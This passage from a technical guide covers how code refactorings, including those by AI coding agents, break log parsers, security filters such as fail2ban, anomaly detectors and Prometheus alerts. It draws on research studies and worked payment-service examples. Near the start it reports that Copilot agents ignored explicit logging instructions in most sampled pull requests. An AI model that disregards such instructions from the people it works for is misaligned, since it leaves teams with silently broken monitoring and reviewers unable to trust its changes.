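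The study's best-known result is that agents failed to comply with logging requests 67% of the time. This was 10 of 15 pull requests, all by GitHub's Copilot, whose issues contained a logging instruction. Copilot complied with two of five requests to add logs, three of eight to modify them and neither of two to remove them. With so few cases, a 95% confidence interval for the true failure rate runs from about 42% to 85%. Copilot complied with three of 11 detailed requests and two of four vague ones, but these numbers are too small to compare.

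The other 46 instructions came from the standing files. Agents complied with three of the 36 instructions to add logs and all ten instructions to remove them. Those ten all came from one project, whose file tells agents to delete their debugging statements before they commit, and the agents may have complied simply by never writing any.

The result for added logs is also hard to interpret. A standing instruction applies to every pull request, including those where there is no reason to add a log message, so the other 33 cases aren't necessarily refusals. Some agents may never have received the file. Overall, agents with a logging instruction changed logging in 14.8% of their pull requests, compared with 20.8% for agents without one, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

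None of the evidence shows whether agents follow the instruction that matters most for refactoring, which is to leave existing log messages and metric names alone. It is easy to add "do not reword log messages" to a project's instruction file, but a reviewer shouldn't assume that the agent obeyed. Ouatiti and colleagues recommend automatic checks instead, because a check can block a change that breaks the rule.

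### Who corrects the logs afterwards

Developers often revise a pull request before merging it. Ouatiti and colleagues tracked changes to logging statements during these revisions and attributed each edit to a person or a bot. In agents' pull requests, people made 72.5% of these edits.

The paper describes these edits as repairs and the people who make them as "silent janitors", but it counts every later edit, whether or not the original statement was faulty. Among pull requests that changed logging, later commits revised the logging in 77.2% of those by agents and 81.6% of those by people. So agents' logs don't seem to create extra work, but people still do most of the revising. The split between people and bots is approximate, since a person can commit code that an AI system wrote.

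Only 2.18% of the agents' pull requests received a review comment about logging, almost the same share as for people's, and bots wrote about three quarters of those comments. A lack of comments about the logs in a pull request is therefore very weak evidence that anybody checked them.

Pull requests whose logging was later revised were larger, with a median of 2,702 changed lines compared with 231 for the rest. A small refactoring that affects one important log message is therefore less likely to be revisited.

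### Whether agents can restore lost telemetry

A team might ask an agent to restore telemetry that a refactoring removed. Tao, Zhang and colleagues tested this with GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.5 Flash in *Can Large Language Models Generate Observability-Aware Code?* (2026). OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have since released newer models, which may do better.

The researchers took 1,223 pieces of code from ten open-source and eight industrial projects. They deleted only the logging statements, metric updates and tracing code, and gave an agent access to the whole project. They then compared the agent's version with the original using two scores. The position score measures whether the agent put telemetry in the same places. The content score measures whether the statements there contained the same words, counting both names in the code and message text.

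Both are F1 scores, which run from 0 to 1 and combine two fractions. For content, they work like this:

```
precision = shared words / words in the agent's statement
recall    = shared words / words in the original statement
F1        = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)
```

The payment service example shows roughly what a content score means in practice. The original logging statement contains the words *payment*, *failed*, *for*, *order* and *id*, and the agent's replacement contains *gateway*, *call*, *failed*, *step*, *order* and *id*. They share three words, so precision is 3/6, recall is 3/5 and the content score is about 0.55. The log parser in the example found nothing after this change. Even a perfect score wouldn't guarantee a match, because the measure ignores word order and capitalization.

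The researchers tried three kinds of prompt, and no model's average content score exceeded 0.40 with any of them. Each cell shows the position score, then the content score.

| What the prompt contained | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.8 | Gemini 3.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| No mention of telemetry | 0.55 / 0.36 | 0.58 / 0.29 | 0.28 / 0.24 |
| A request to improve telemetry | 0.51 / 0.26 | 0.53 / 0.29 | 0.31 / 0.20 |
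| Examples from the same file | 0.59 / 0.38 | 0.63 / 0.40 | 0.45 / 0.37 |

The agents were better at choosing where to put telemetry statements than what to put in them. A general request to improve telemetry did not help with content. Agents wrote more than twice as many statements (an average of 4.9 instead of 2.1), but many didn't match anything in the original. Examples from the same file helped all three models.

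An agent that refactors has an easier task, because it can see the original statements and copy them. The scores therefore don't predict how much telemetry a refactoring would lose. They are more relevant when an agent rewrites a function from scratch, or when someone discovers months later that a signal is missing. In the second case, the team should recover the old statement from the project's version history. An agent's substitute might be just as useful to a person reading the log, but a monitor that matches the old wording would still miss it.

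### Whether failures appear in the logs agents write

Tao and colleagues also asked whether telemetry written by agents reveals real faults. They gave each model 200 descriptions of systems made up of several small services, such as online shops and booking sites, and had it write the complete code. They then ran the systems and deliberately caused 13 kinds of failure (fault injection), including stopping the database, delaying the network and setting a clock wrong. They planned to inject 1,615 faults per model.

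A fault counted as visible only if the logs contained evidence specific to it, such as a refused database connection, and not just a record of an ordinary request. By this measure, 4.95% of the faults were visible in the logs for GPT-5.5, 6.32% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 13.99% for Gemini 3.5 Flash.

Some of the systems never ran, and the researchers counted their faults as invisible. Among the systems that ran, between 136 and 154 of each model's 200, the logs revealed 6.56%, 8.28% and 20.62% of the faults, in the same order.

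Faults that produce an error by themselves were the easiest to see. Across the three models, the logs showed the fault in 27.45% of cases when another service returned an error, and in 20.33% when the researchers shut down a running service. They showed it in only 1.44% of cases when the processor was overloaded and 1.26% when the clock was wrong. In one clock test, the system kept logging successful requests throughout the fault.

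These rates may make agents' telemetry look worse than it is. The researchers searched only logs, but a team would normally detect an overloaded processor from a metric. They also didn't inject the same faults into systems written by people, so the study can't show that agents do worse than human programmers. And because the agents wrote these systems from scratch, the results are weak evidence about existing telemetry that an agent only has to preserve. The results are more relevant when a refactoring adds new error handling, because the new code may not report a failure even if the system logs a lot.

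Finally, the researchers tried written guidance. They studied about 200 changes that experienced engineers had made while dealing with real failures, and condensed them into a short set of principles. These included logging calls to other services and recording status codes, retry counts and the causes of errors. With this guidance, the share of faults that left a recognisable sign in the logs rose from 4.95% to 13.62% for GPT-5.5, from 6.32% to 7.31% for Claude Opus 4.8 and from 13.99% to 16.53% for Gemini 3.5 Flash, so more than four in five still left none. Content scores in the restoration test rose by no more than 0.012.

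## Checking changed log lines against the parsers and filters that read them

Human programmers, not an AI agent, caused the best-documented case of restructured code breaking a log filter. When they restructured OpenSSH, the remote-login software, a small change in its log lines stopped a popular security tool from detecting attacks.

### How a new program name disabled a security filter

Many administrators use a program called fail2ban to protect internet servers from constant password guessing. It reads the server's log and blocks any address with too many failed logins. To recognise a failed login, it compares each line with a list of patterns, which usually begin with the name of the program that wrote the line.

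Until July 2024 that program was `sshd`. In version 9.8, OpenSSH (2024) split it in two. `sshd` now only waits for new connections, and a new program, `sshd-session`, handles each one. The developers wanted the waiting part to be much smaller, which was possible because it no longer had to support the SSH protocol. Failed logins now happen in `sshd-session`, so the log lines about them carry the new name. Without the date, the server's name and the port, the lines look like this:

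```
Old: sshd[12345]: Invalid user postgres from 10.1.2.3
New: sshd-session[12345]: Invalid user postgres from 10.1.2.3
```

The new line comes from a later bug report, and the old one shows what an earlier version would have written. Both record an attempt to log in as "postgres", an account that doesn't exist on the server. The name at the front comes from the program, not the logging statement, so the statement didn't have to change. A reviewer who looked only for edited logging statements could have missed the difference. Moving a Java class can cause a similar problem, because it can rename the class's logger without changing any message.

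fail2ban's filter expected the process number directly after `sshd` and found `-session` there instead, so the line didn't match. Dellwing (2024), in *Adjust sshd filter for OpenSSH 9.8 new daemon name*, corrected the expected name on 2 July, the day after the release:

```
Before: _daemon = sshd
After:  _daemon = (?:sshd(?:-session)?)
```

The question mark makes `-session` optional, so the new pattern matches lines from both old and new versions of OpenSSH. On 3 July, Tóth (2024) reported the failure to the maintainers of Gentoo, a Linux distribution, in *net-analyzer/fail2ban-1.1.0 no longer filters ssh auth failures*. The maintainers patched their copy of fail2ban the next day.

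That was quick, but the fix was incomplete. Many Linux systems keep their logs in a journal, where each record has named fields. When fail2ban reads from the journal, it selects records by these fields before it applies its patterns, and the selection contained the old name too. sebres (2024) added the new one on 11 August:

```
Before: journalmatch = _SYSTEMD_UNIT=sshd.service + _COMM=sshd
After:  journalmatch = _SYSTEMD_UNIT=sshd.service + _COMM=sshd + _COMM=sshd-session
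```

The plus signs mean "or". On machines where the service is named `sshd.service`, the old selection still worked because the first condition held. But one user of Fedora, another Linux distribution, had a machine that gave every connection its own service name. Neither condition matched its records, so fail2ban never checked them against its patterns. The user explained this on 5 October in the discussion of Horák's (2024) bug report, *update for openssh 9.8*. Three days later, Fedora released an update with only the first fix. Poplawski (2024) added the second in December, in *Add upstream fix for sshd filter (rhbz#2332945)*.

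The problem lasted longer on FreeBSD. In March 2025, Schubert (2025) added filters for `sshd-session` to *security/py-fail2ban* but kept the old ones because some users still ran an older OpenSSH, so administrators had to choose the right filter themselves. In August, Kimura (2025) reported in *security/py-fail2ban* that settings that had worked for years had stopped working after an upgrade to FreeBSD 14.3.

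Schubert then removed the old filters so that nobody could pick the wrong one. Kimura switched to a new filter, and fail2ban again detected nothing. Another user, Nicholas Taylor, found that fail2ban's default settings listed the log file's location under the old filter's name and had no entry for the new one, so fail2ban had no file to read. Taylor had already tested the new patterns directly on the log, and they had matched many lines. Anyone who ran only that test would have concluded that the filter worked. It is safer to fail a login on purpose and check that fail2ban records it.

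Schubert restored the old filters on 20 August, but users were still asking for help in October 2025. fail2ban's developers had corrected the pattern more than a year before that, but only in a pre-release version. Debian, another Linux distribution, was still packaging the uncorrected version 1.1.0 in May 2026, according to its *News for package fail2ban*. It relied on its own patches, such as *update-ssh-9.8.diff*.

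Miller (2024), in *Call for testing*, had given notice on 18 June that some OpenSSH messages would carry the name `sshd-session`, and the release notes repeated it. Some people who depended on the old name either missed the notice or didn't act on it. A reviewer can still ask which programs, loggers or messages an agent's change will rename, and search the inventory of monitors for the old names.

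Some administrators noticed the failure only because they also had monitoring that didn't depend on fail2ban. In a forum thread, *Fail2ban 1.1.0 and new OpenSSH_9.9p2 in FreeBSD 14.3-RELEASE*, a user wrote that the daily security reports, which are drawn from the same log, had filled up with failed logins again. The harm may have been limited, since OpenSSH 9.8 also began to block addresses that repeatedly fail to log in, and none of the people who reported the failure mentioned a break-in.

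### How many log messages survive a rewrite

In *An exploratory study of the evolution of communicated information* (2013), Shang, Jiang and colleagues measured how often log messages change by running successive releases of three systems, giving every release of a system the same work. They ran ten releases of Hadoop, which processes large amounts of data on many computers, five of the database PostgreSQL, and nine of a commercial communication system they could not name. Each Hadoop release counted the words in 5 gigabytes of data and searched it for one word. Each PostgreSQL release answered an online shop's database queries for two hours, and each release of the commercial system went through an eight-hour simulation of normal use.

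The researchers reduced each log to its templates and compared them with those of the previous release. Small releases changed few templates. In Hadoop 0.20.2, for example, 95.2% stayed the same. But in Hadoop 0.18.0 and 0.21.0, only 38.7% did. Both releases contained large internal rewrites. In 0.18.0, developers replaced the classes that represent jobs, and in 0.21.0 they replaced the component that divides work among computers. Both releases also added features and fixed bugs, so they weren't pure refactorings.

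The figure of 38.7% is a share of the new release's templates, so every added message lowers it. For a team with existing monitors, it matters more what happened to the old templates. The study's percentages imply these counts:

| Hadoop release | Templates in the release before | Kept unchanged | Modified | Deleted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.18.0 | 70 | 36 (51%) | 20 (29%) | 14 (20%) |
| 0.21.0 | 124 | 65 (52%) | 25 (20%) | 34 (27%) |

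A team with an exact pattern for every message would have had to fix or drop about half of its patterns each time.

Perhaps few of these changes affected a real monitor. Shang and colleagues also looked through 637 items in the issue tracker of Chukwa, a program that collects Hadoop's logs, and found only six that resulted from changes to those logs. In one, a parser failed when Hadoop began to spread a log entry over several lines. Six is a minimum, because users can't report failures they haven't noticed.

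### Eight ways to change a message

Shang and colleagues sorted the modified messages into eight types. They found six by comparing logs and the other two, changed levels and changed arguments, by reading the source code. They called a change avoidable if it added no information, recoverable if a well-written parser could handle it, and unavoidable if people would have to adapt the parser. The examples come from Hadoop, and *n*, *m* and *q* stand for numbers.

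| Type | Before | After | The study's verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rephrasing | `Hadoop mapred Reduce task fetch n bytes` | `Hadoop MapReduce task Reduce fetch n bytes` | Avoidable |
| Redundant information | `Task is in COMMIT_PENDING` | `Task is in commit_pending, status: COMMIT_PENDING` | Avoidable |
| Added information | `memory limit n MaxSingleShuffleLimit m` | The same, followed by `mergeThreshold q` | Recoverable |
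| Changed level | INFO | DEBUG | Recoverable |
| Changed argument | The log prints a whole `checkpoint` object | The log prints only the checkpoint's path | Recoverable |
| Deleted information | `Got n map output known output m` | `Got n output` | Unavoidable |
| Merging | `MapTask record buffer` and `MapTask data buffer` | `MapTask buffer` | Unavoidable |
| Splitting | `Adding task to tasktracker` | `Adding Map Task to tasktracker` and `Adding Reduce Task to tasktracker` | Unavoidable |

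In the logs that the systems wrote, the shares differed widely:

| | Hadoop | Commercial system | PostgreSQL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoidable | 71.8% | 40.7% | 10.0% |
| Recoverable | 14.1% | 52.5% | 80.0% |
| Unavoidable | 14.1% | 6.8% | 10.0% |

The PostgreSQL column covers only about ten modified messages. PostgreSQL's source code contains many more, and 68.1% of the modifications there were avoidable, close to Hadoop's 70.0%.

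Most of the avoidable changes were rephrasings, and these clustered in the releases with large rewrites. When Hadoop's developers replaced the "mapred" component with "MapReduce", the name changed in the log messages too, although the new component did the same job. They also renamed "task" to "attempt", which broke monitoring tools. An agent that renames a class or concept throughout a project can easily do the same. A reviewer can accept the new name in the code and ask the agent to restore the old one in the log messages.

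The agent's change to the payment service combines several types. It rephrases "Payment failed for order N" as "Gateway call failed: step=charge order=N" and adds the step. It would also merge messages if other functions with their own error messages began to use the shared helper. The reviewer could ask for a message that keeps the old text and adds the step at the end:

```
Payment failed for order 1042 step=charge
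```

The customer-support parser would still find this line, unless its pattern required the line to end after the order number. Even a full stop at the end of a line can affect parsing. *Examining the stability of logging statements* (Kabinna, Bezemer and colleagues, 2017) describes a Hadoop parser that developers had adapted to a new format in which every line ended with a full stop. The parser then no longer worked properly on older log files, whose lines often lacked the full stop.

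### Messages that a normal run doesn't produce

A reviewer might run the old and new versions and compare their logs. This catches changes to common messages, but when Shang and colleagues ran Hadoop and PostgreSQL, less than 10% of the logging statements in the source code produced a message. The rest were in code that didn't execute during the runs, such as error handling, or had a log level that was turned off in the settings.

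In PostgreSQL 8.3, developers replaced "can't" with "cannot" in all the logging statements. None of the changed messages appeared in the test runs, so comparing normal logs from before and after the change would not have revealed a problem with a filter that searched for "can't". The filter would then have missed the next real error.

Error messages may also be less stable than routine ones. In Hadoop, 22% of the logging statements at ERROR level existed in only one of the releases studied, compared with 15% at INFO level. So the messages that alerts depend on most can be the most likely to change and the hardest to produce in a test. A reviewer needs to compare the logging statements in the source code as well as the logs, and to trigger at least the failures that important monitors are meant to detect.

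### Whether a lower log level is harmless

Shang and colleagues counted a changed level as recoverable, because a robust parser would probably not be affected by it. But a parser can only read a line that exists. Suppose an agent decides that a refused card is an ordinary event and lowers the level of "Payment failed for order N", without changing its text. If the payment service discards everything below INFO, which is a common setting, the monitors are affected as follows:

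| New level | Customer-support parser | Weekly report of ERROR messages |
|---|---|---|
| WARN or INFO | Still finds every failed payment | Shows none |
| DEBUG | Finds none | Shows none |

Kabinna and colleagues disagreed with Shang and colleagues, writing that lowering a message from INFO to DEBUG is very likely to break log processing tools. Shang and colleagues' own observation that Hadoop doesn't write its TRACE messages by default supports this. fail2ban also depends on log levels. According to a comment in FreeBSD's copy of the filter, one of its patterns works only if the administrator has set OpenSSH to the more detailed VERBOSE level.

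A reviewer should treat a lowered log level as a deleted message until someone has checked which levels the running service records. About 9% of the modified logging statements in Hadoop's source code had a new level, so level changes aren't rare. Raising a level can also cause problems, because an alert that counts ERROR messages may fire when nothing has gone wrong.

Changes to a log statement's arguments need similar care. Kabinna and colleagues mention a change in Hadoop that switched a variable from kilobytes to bytes. If a log message contains such a value, its template stays the same and every parser still reads the line, but the number is about a thousand times larger. An alert on memory use could then fire immediately and keep firing.

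### How soon logging statements change

Kabinna and colleagues tracked individual logging statements through the history of four Java projects and found that between 20% and 45% changed at least once. An earlier version of the study with the same title, *Examining the Stability of Logging Statements* (Kabinna, Shang and colleagues, 2016), gives the shares as 21.2% for Liferay, 28% for ActiveMQ, 35.2% for Camel and 44.6% for CloudStack.

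The median time from adding a statement to first changing it ranged from one to 17 days, depending on the project. Many statements probably changed before any release contained them, so 20–45% overstates how often a monitor in use would lose the message it looks for. The timing also suggests that a team shouldn't build an alert on a message added last week.

The researchers also trained a statistical model to predict which new statements would change. Of the statements it marked as likely to change, 83–91% did, and it caught 65–85% of all those that changed. One useful sign was how much of the file the statement's developer had written. Developers who had written less than a fifth of the file had added the statements affected by 27–67% of all changes.

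The projects' histories end in 2015, so the model provides no direct evidence about agents, though an agent new to a project might seem to fit that description. Such a model also predicts only whether a statement will change, which a reviewer looking at the change already knows. It is more useful for choosing which messages a new monitor should rely on.

### How a log parser builds its templates

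The customer-support parser in the payment example has one fixed pattern, so after the agent's change it matches nothing. Other parsers infer their templates from the messages they receive. They always assign a message to some template, which makes their failures harder to recognise.

Drain is a widely used parser of this kind. It sorts messages with a tree of fixed depth, which saves it from comparing each message with every template. A simplified version works like this:

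1. Split the message into words at the spaces and count them.
2. Look only at templates with the same number of words and the same first word.
3. Calculate how similar the message is to each of these templates.
4. If the best similarity reaches a threshold, add the message to that template and replace any words that differ with `<*>`. Otherwise, start a new template.

The similarity is a simple fraction:

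```
similarity = positions where the words are the same / number of words
```

With a threshold of 0.5, the parser handles the payment service's old messages as follows:

| Message | Best similarity | Template afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| `Payment failed for order 1042` | None to compare with | `Payment failed for order 1042` |
| `Payment failed for order 1043` | 4/5 = 0.8 | `Payment failed for order <*>` |

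After two messages, the parser has learned that the order number varies. Then the team deploys the agent's version:

| Message | Best similarity | Template afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| `Gateway call failed: step=charge order=1044` | No template starts with "Gateway" | `Gateway call failed: step=charge order=1044` |
| `Gateway call failed: step=charge order=1045` | 4/5 = 0.8 | `Gateway call failed: step=charge <*>` |
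| `Gateway call failed: step=verify order=1046` | 3/5 = 0.6 | `Gateway call failed: <*> <*>` |

The new messages have five words, like the old ones, but start with a different word, so the parser never compares them with the old template and treats them as an unknown event. The old template stays in the parser's list but matches no new messages, so an alert that counts its matches reads zero.

The agent added the step so that people could tell failed verifications from failed charges, but the parser put both into one template. A threshold of 0.7 would have kept them separate. The extracted value also changed from `1044` to `order=1044`, which customer support's software may not accept as an order number.

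A rewording can also merge a message with an existing template. Suppose the agent leaves the failure message alone, but the service also writes "Payment succeeded: order 1041" after each successful payment. This has four words, so the parser keeps it separate. The agent makes the two messages consistent by changing this one to "Payment succeeded for order 1041". Now it has five words, and three of them match the failure template:

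```
Existing template:  Payment failed    for order <*>
New message:        Payment succeeded for order 1041
Similarity:         3/5 = 0.6
Template afterwards: Payment <*> for order <*>
```

Successes and failures now share a template. If 30 of 1,000 payments fail, an alert on this template counts all 1,000 events instead of the 30 failures. A reviewer would probably have welcomed the more consistent wording.

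The same error occurs when parsing real logs. Le and Zhang (2021), in *Log-based Anomaly Detection Without Log Parsing*, ran Drain and three other parsers on logs from two supercomputers. Drain gave the same template, "machine check" followed by a placeholder, to "machine check enable", which is normal, and "machine check interrupt", which indicates a fault. Software that read only the templates couldn't tell the two messages apart.

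Parser settings that suit one version of a program may not suit the next. *EvLog* (Huo, Lee and colleagues, 2023) reports that the log parser Drain parsed some messages inconsistently between two versions of Spark, a system for processing large data sets. Before merging a change, teams that use a parser like Drain can compare the templates it produces for the old and new versions and look for templates that are new, missing or have gained a placeholder.

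### Detectors that learn what normal logs look like

Some monitors learn from past logs what normal operation looks like and report deviations from it, rather than searching for patterns of particular failures. According to *LLM4Log* (2026), a review of log analysis with language models, these anomaly detectors usually divide the log into sequences, convert each sequence into a form that a model can process, and calculate a score or label for it.

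DeepLog, an early neural-network detector, predicts which log template should come next and reports an anomaly if a different one appears. It can't predict a template it has never seen, so it reports every reworded message as an anomaly.

To measure the effect on real logs, Huo and colleagues ran 22 kinds of task on versions 2 and 3 of Spark and caused 18 types of fault, such as stopped processes and lost network connections. Developers had reworded only 1.49% of the logging statements between the two versions, but these statements produced 8.75% of the messages because they were among the most frequently run.

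The researchers trained detectors on logs from Spark 2 and tested them on logs from both versions. Precision is the share of reported messages that indicated a fault, and recall is the share of all fault-indicating messages that the detector reported.

| Detector | Precision, Spark 2 | Recall, Spark 2 | Precision, Spark 3 | Recall, Spark 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepLog | 0.862 | 0.952 | 0.017 | 0.947 |
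| LogAnomaly | 0.931 | 0.939 | 0.020 | 0.923 |
| EvLog | 0.970 | 0.974 | 0.922 | 0.700 |

After the upgrade, DeepLog and LogAnomaly still reported nearly all the real problems, but about 98 of every 100 messages they reported were normal. A team would notice this many false alarms immediately and might switch the detector off.

EvLog, the researchers' own detector, groups messages with similar meanings, so it can recognise many reworded ones. After the upgrade, most of its reports were still correct, but it missed 30% of the messages that indicated a fault, up from under 3%. Missed faults are harder to notice because they produce no alarm.

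### Detectors designed for changing logs

LogRobust, published in 2019, was an early attempt to make detectors work on reworded messages. According to Le and Zhang, it represents each template as a list of numbers based on the meanings of its words, giving more weight to distinctive words. Templates with similar meanings get similar numbers, so a neural network trained on the old wording may recognise the new wording. LogRobust still needs Drain to produce the templates, and it can't recover a distinction that Drain has removed.

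More recent detectors use language models. The survey *Large Language Models for Security Operations Centers (2025)* gives software updates as one reason older methods struggle with logs, and lists adaptability to changing logs as an advantage of the newer methods. In *LLM meets ML*, Hadadi, Xu and colleagues (2025) tested this adaptability with FlexLog, which averages the predictions of a language model and several simpler models.

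They used the Spark logs that Huo and colleagues had collected, along with artificially altered copies. To make these, researchers had inserted, deleted or replaced a word in between 5% and 30% of the messages. The table gives F1 scores, which combine precision and recall, for detectors trained on Spark 2:

| Detector | Spark 2, unaltered | Spark 2, 30% altered | Real upgrade to Spark 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
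| DeepLog | 0.475 | 0.160 | 0.122 |
| LogRobust | 0.952 | 0.938 | 0.757 |
| FlexLog | 0.984 | 0.948 | 0.892 |

DeepLog's scores differ from those in the earlier experiment partly because Hadadi and colleagues judged whole sequences instead of single messages. They also removed test sequences that had appeared in the training data, which made the test harder.

FlexLog performed best after the upgrade, but its recall fell from 0.969 to 0.805, so it missed about one in five faulty sequences. In the same test on a Hadoop upgrade, where Huo and colleagues had found only about 3% new messages, FlexLog's F1 score fell only from 0.993 to 0.982. A detector's performance after an upgrade therefore depends heavily on which messages have changed.

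LogRobust's score barely changed with the artificial changes but fell by a fifth with the real upgrade. Hadadi and colleagues suggest that the artificial changes were too small to matter, especially in sequences of up to 1,818 messages. For example, one long message about user permissions was changed only by adding the word "so". The upgrade also changed which messages appeared and in what order, which may have made it harder for LogRobust to handle.

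An agent's rewrite of a logging statement can differ from these artificial changes. In the payment service, the agent kept two of the original message's four fixed words and added three others. The artificial test alters a set percentage of the messages, but a reworded logging statement changes every message it writes from then on. The agent also moved the statement into a helper function, so messages from different parts of a program could end up with the same text. A good score at 30% altered messages is therefore weak evidence that a detector would still work after a refactoring. The Spark upgrade is a better guide, although people wrote those changes. Nobody appears to have tested these detectors on logs from programs that agents had refactored.

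Anomaly detectors are also limited by their training data. *AnomalyGen* (Li, Huo et al., 2026) found that public log collections cover less than 10% of the templates in the source code of the systems that wrote them. Most of the messages a program can write are therefore missing from the detector's training data, even before anyone rewords them. AnomalyGen tries to fill this gap by generating logs from the source code. It traces possible paths through the program, uses a language model to check that each path makes sense and fill in realistic values, and labels the resulting sequences as normal or faulty. Adding this data improved the results of 12 detectors on two systems.

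A team could in principle use this method to prepare a detector for a refactored program before release, but the published results don't cover that use. Retraining the detector on logs from the new version is simpler, but the team has to collect those logs while the program is known to be healthy. If the refactoring introduced a fault, the detector may learn to treat it as normal.

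## Checking changed metrics against the alerts built on them

Some log parsers can tolerate a reworded message, but a monitoring system usually looks up a metric by its exact name. A refactoring can break that lookup, or keep the name but change what the metric measures. The examples below use Prometheus, a widely used open-source system that collects metrics from running programs and checks alert rules against them.

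### How an alert rule finds and judges its data

Prometheus stores metrics as time series, which are lists of readings with the time of each. As Prometheus' *Data model* explains, a series is identified by its metric name together with its labels. If the payment service labelled its failures by country, these would be two separate series:

```
payment_failures{country="DE"}
payment_failures{country="FR"}
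```

Adding a label, removing one or changing its value starts a new series. Prometheus does not link it to the old one.

The payment service's alert could look like this:

```
alert: PaymentsFailing
expr:  sum(rate(payment_failures[5m]))
       / sum(rate(payment_requests[5m])) > 0.02
for:   2m
```

`rate(...[5m])` calculates how fast a counter rose over the last five minutes, and `sum` adds up all the series of that metric. Following Prometheus' *Alerting rules*, the system then proceeds like this:

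1. At regular intervals, it evaluates the expression after `expr`. The comparison `> 0.02` acts as a filter, which keeps a value above 0.02 and discards any other.
2. If at least one value is left, the alert is active. Because of the `for` line, it stays pending until it has been active for two minutes, and then it fires.
3. If no value is left, the alert is inactive. An alert that was firing stops, unless the rule has a `keep_firing_for` line that extends it.

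Suppose 1,000 payment requests arrive each minute and 50 fail. The expression gives 50/1,000, or 5%, which passes the filter, so the alert fires. If only 10 fail, the filter discards the 1% and the result is empty. This rule therefore normally returns an empty result when the service is healthy.

### Why a renamed counter raises no alert

If an agent renames `payment_failures` to `gateway_failures` and updates every mention of it in the source code, the alert rule still has the old name because it is in another system.

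| | Failures | Requests | Ratio | Left after the filter | Alert |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old name, 10 failures a minute | 10 | 1,000 | 1% | Nothing | Off |
| Old name, 50 failures a minute | 50 | 1,000 | 5% | 5% | Fires |
| New name, 50 failures a minute | No data | 1,000 | No data | Nothing | Off |

Chronosphere, a monitoring company, points out that arithmetic on Prometheus metrics returns nothing if one of the operands is missing. Prometheus doesn't treat the missing counter as zero or report an error. Renaming the requests counter would have the same effect.

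An alert for low values won't catch a missing metric either. A rule that fires when `sum(rate(payment_requests[5m])) < 1` will detect a real drop in payments because the counter still exists. If the counter disappears, there is no value to compare with 1, so the alert doesn't fire.

If a team deploys the renamed counter while the alert is firing, the alert stops once the old readings leave the five-minute window. An engineer could easily conclude that the deployment fixed the problem. Prometheus recommends `keep_firing_for` partly to prevent such false resolutions, but the setting only delays them.

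Some rules replace a missing value with zero, often to avoid gaps in a chart. In Prometheus, a team can do this by adding `or vector(0)` to the query for failures. After the renaming, the chart would show a steady failure rate of 0%, which looks healthier than a gap.

Prometheus can't warn about every empty result, because many are correct. Even a query without a threshold can return nothing because no failure has occurred yet and the series doesn't exist. Robust Perception, a Prometheus consultancy, notes that Prometheus has no way to determine which series should exist. An empty result also has many possible causes. Cloudflare's documentation for pint, a tool that checks Prometheus rules, lists causes including a missing metric, a service that has stopped reporting, the wrong server, and a label that the metric never has. The announcement of pint describes a pet peeve, an upgrade that renames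 metrics and silences some alerts.

Prometheus users can write a separate alert that fires when a metric is missing, and Grafana Labs, which makes charting and alerting software, treats "no data" as a separate case. Without such a check, the problem can easily reach customers. Checkmk's *Fix absence of Prometheus metrics data coming from newer Thanos versions* (2026) describes a case in which Thanos, which stores and serves Prometheus data, changed the structure of its replies, and the monitoring product Checkmk could no longer read some of them. Users could still see how much memory and processor time their programs had requested, but not how much they were using, and alerts on actual use would not have fired.

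### Other ways a refactoring can change a metric

The effect of a change depends on how the alert rule uses the metric. The table gives the usual results, and the explanations follow.

| Change | What happens to an alert |
|---|---|
| New name | It stops, because the query returns nothing |
| Dropped label | It stops if the rule selects a value of that label, and can read a wrong value if the rule groups by the label or excludes a value |
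| Added label | It may stop if the rule handles each series separately, but usually keeps working if the rule adds them all up |
| New unit | It fires falsely if the numbers get larger, and stops if they get smaller |
| Different histogram buckets | It reads a wrong value, so it may fire falsely or stay off |
| Counter moved to another point in the code | It reads a wrong value, so it may fire falsely or stay off |
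| Error caught before the code counts it | It reads too low a value and may stay off |

**Dropping a label can stop an alert from firing.** Suppose the payment alert calculates a failure rate for each country. Of 1,000 payments a minute, 100 come from Germany. Ten of those fail, and all other payments succeed. Germany's failure rate is 10%, so the alert fires. If an agent drops the `country` label from both counters, the same rule calculates one rate for all countries, 10/1,000 or 1%, and the alert doesn't fire.

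A filter that excludes a value can instead match too much. Prometheus treats a missing label as an empty one, so if a rule excludes test payments with `country!="test"` and the label disappears, every payment passes the filter, including the test payments.

Adding a label to a metric can break alerts because it splits one series into several. An agent might add a `step` label to `payment_failures` to separate failed verifications from failed charges. The payment alert would still work, because `sum` adds the two series back together. But an alert that fires when any single series exceeds 40 failures a minute would miss 25 failed verifications and 25 failed charges in the same minute, even though they total 50. A rule that divides the counters without `sum` would also stop working, because Prometheus by default pairs only series with identical labels.

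Such additions happen in routine maintenance. *Kubernetes 1.34*, a summary of changes to a system that runs programs across many computers, lists more than ten metrics that gained a `group` label. In some rules, extra series make the pairing ambiguous, and Prometheus reports an error. Red Hat found such errors in several recording and alert rules after a test upgrade of OpenShift, its Kubernetes-based product. An error is easier to find than an empty result, but someone still has to read the warning.

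Prometheus compares numbers without checking their units, so an alert can break when an agent changes a metric's unit but not the alert's threshold. If an alert fires when payments take more than 2 seconds and the agent switches the metric to milliseconds, a normal payment of 0.4 seconds is recorded as 400 and sets off the alert. If the threshold is 2,000 milliseconds and the agent switches the metric to seconds, a 5-second delay is recorded as 5 and the alert doesn't fire. Changing a variable's type, one of the most common refactorings by agents, can cause this if the new type stores time in a different unit.

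**Different histogram buckets.** A histogram counts how many measurements fall into each of several ranges, called buckets. Prometheus uses these counts to estimate percentiles, such as the time within which 95% of payments finish. The calculation treats measurements as evenly spread within each bucket, so the estimate depends on where the buckets begin and end.

Suppose 900 of 1,000 payments take less than a second and the other 100 take between one and two seconds. The 95th percentile is the 950th payment, halfway through the slower group:

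```
Buckets end at 1, 2 and 10 seconds:   1 + (2 - 1) × 50/100  = 1.5 seconds
Buckets end at 1 and 10 seconds:      1 + (10 - 1) × 50/100 = 5.5 seconds
```

If an agent removes the two-second limit to simplify the code, an alert set at two seconds fires although no payment has become slower.

Buckets can also hide a delay, because a percentile estimated from them never exceeds the highest limit. According to Kubernetes' plan for overhauling its metrics, the buckets for requests to its central server ended at 8 seconds, though a request could last 60. An alert on a 95th percentile above 10 seconds could therefore never have fired.

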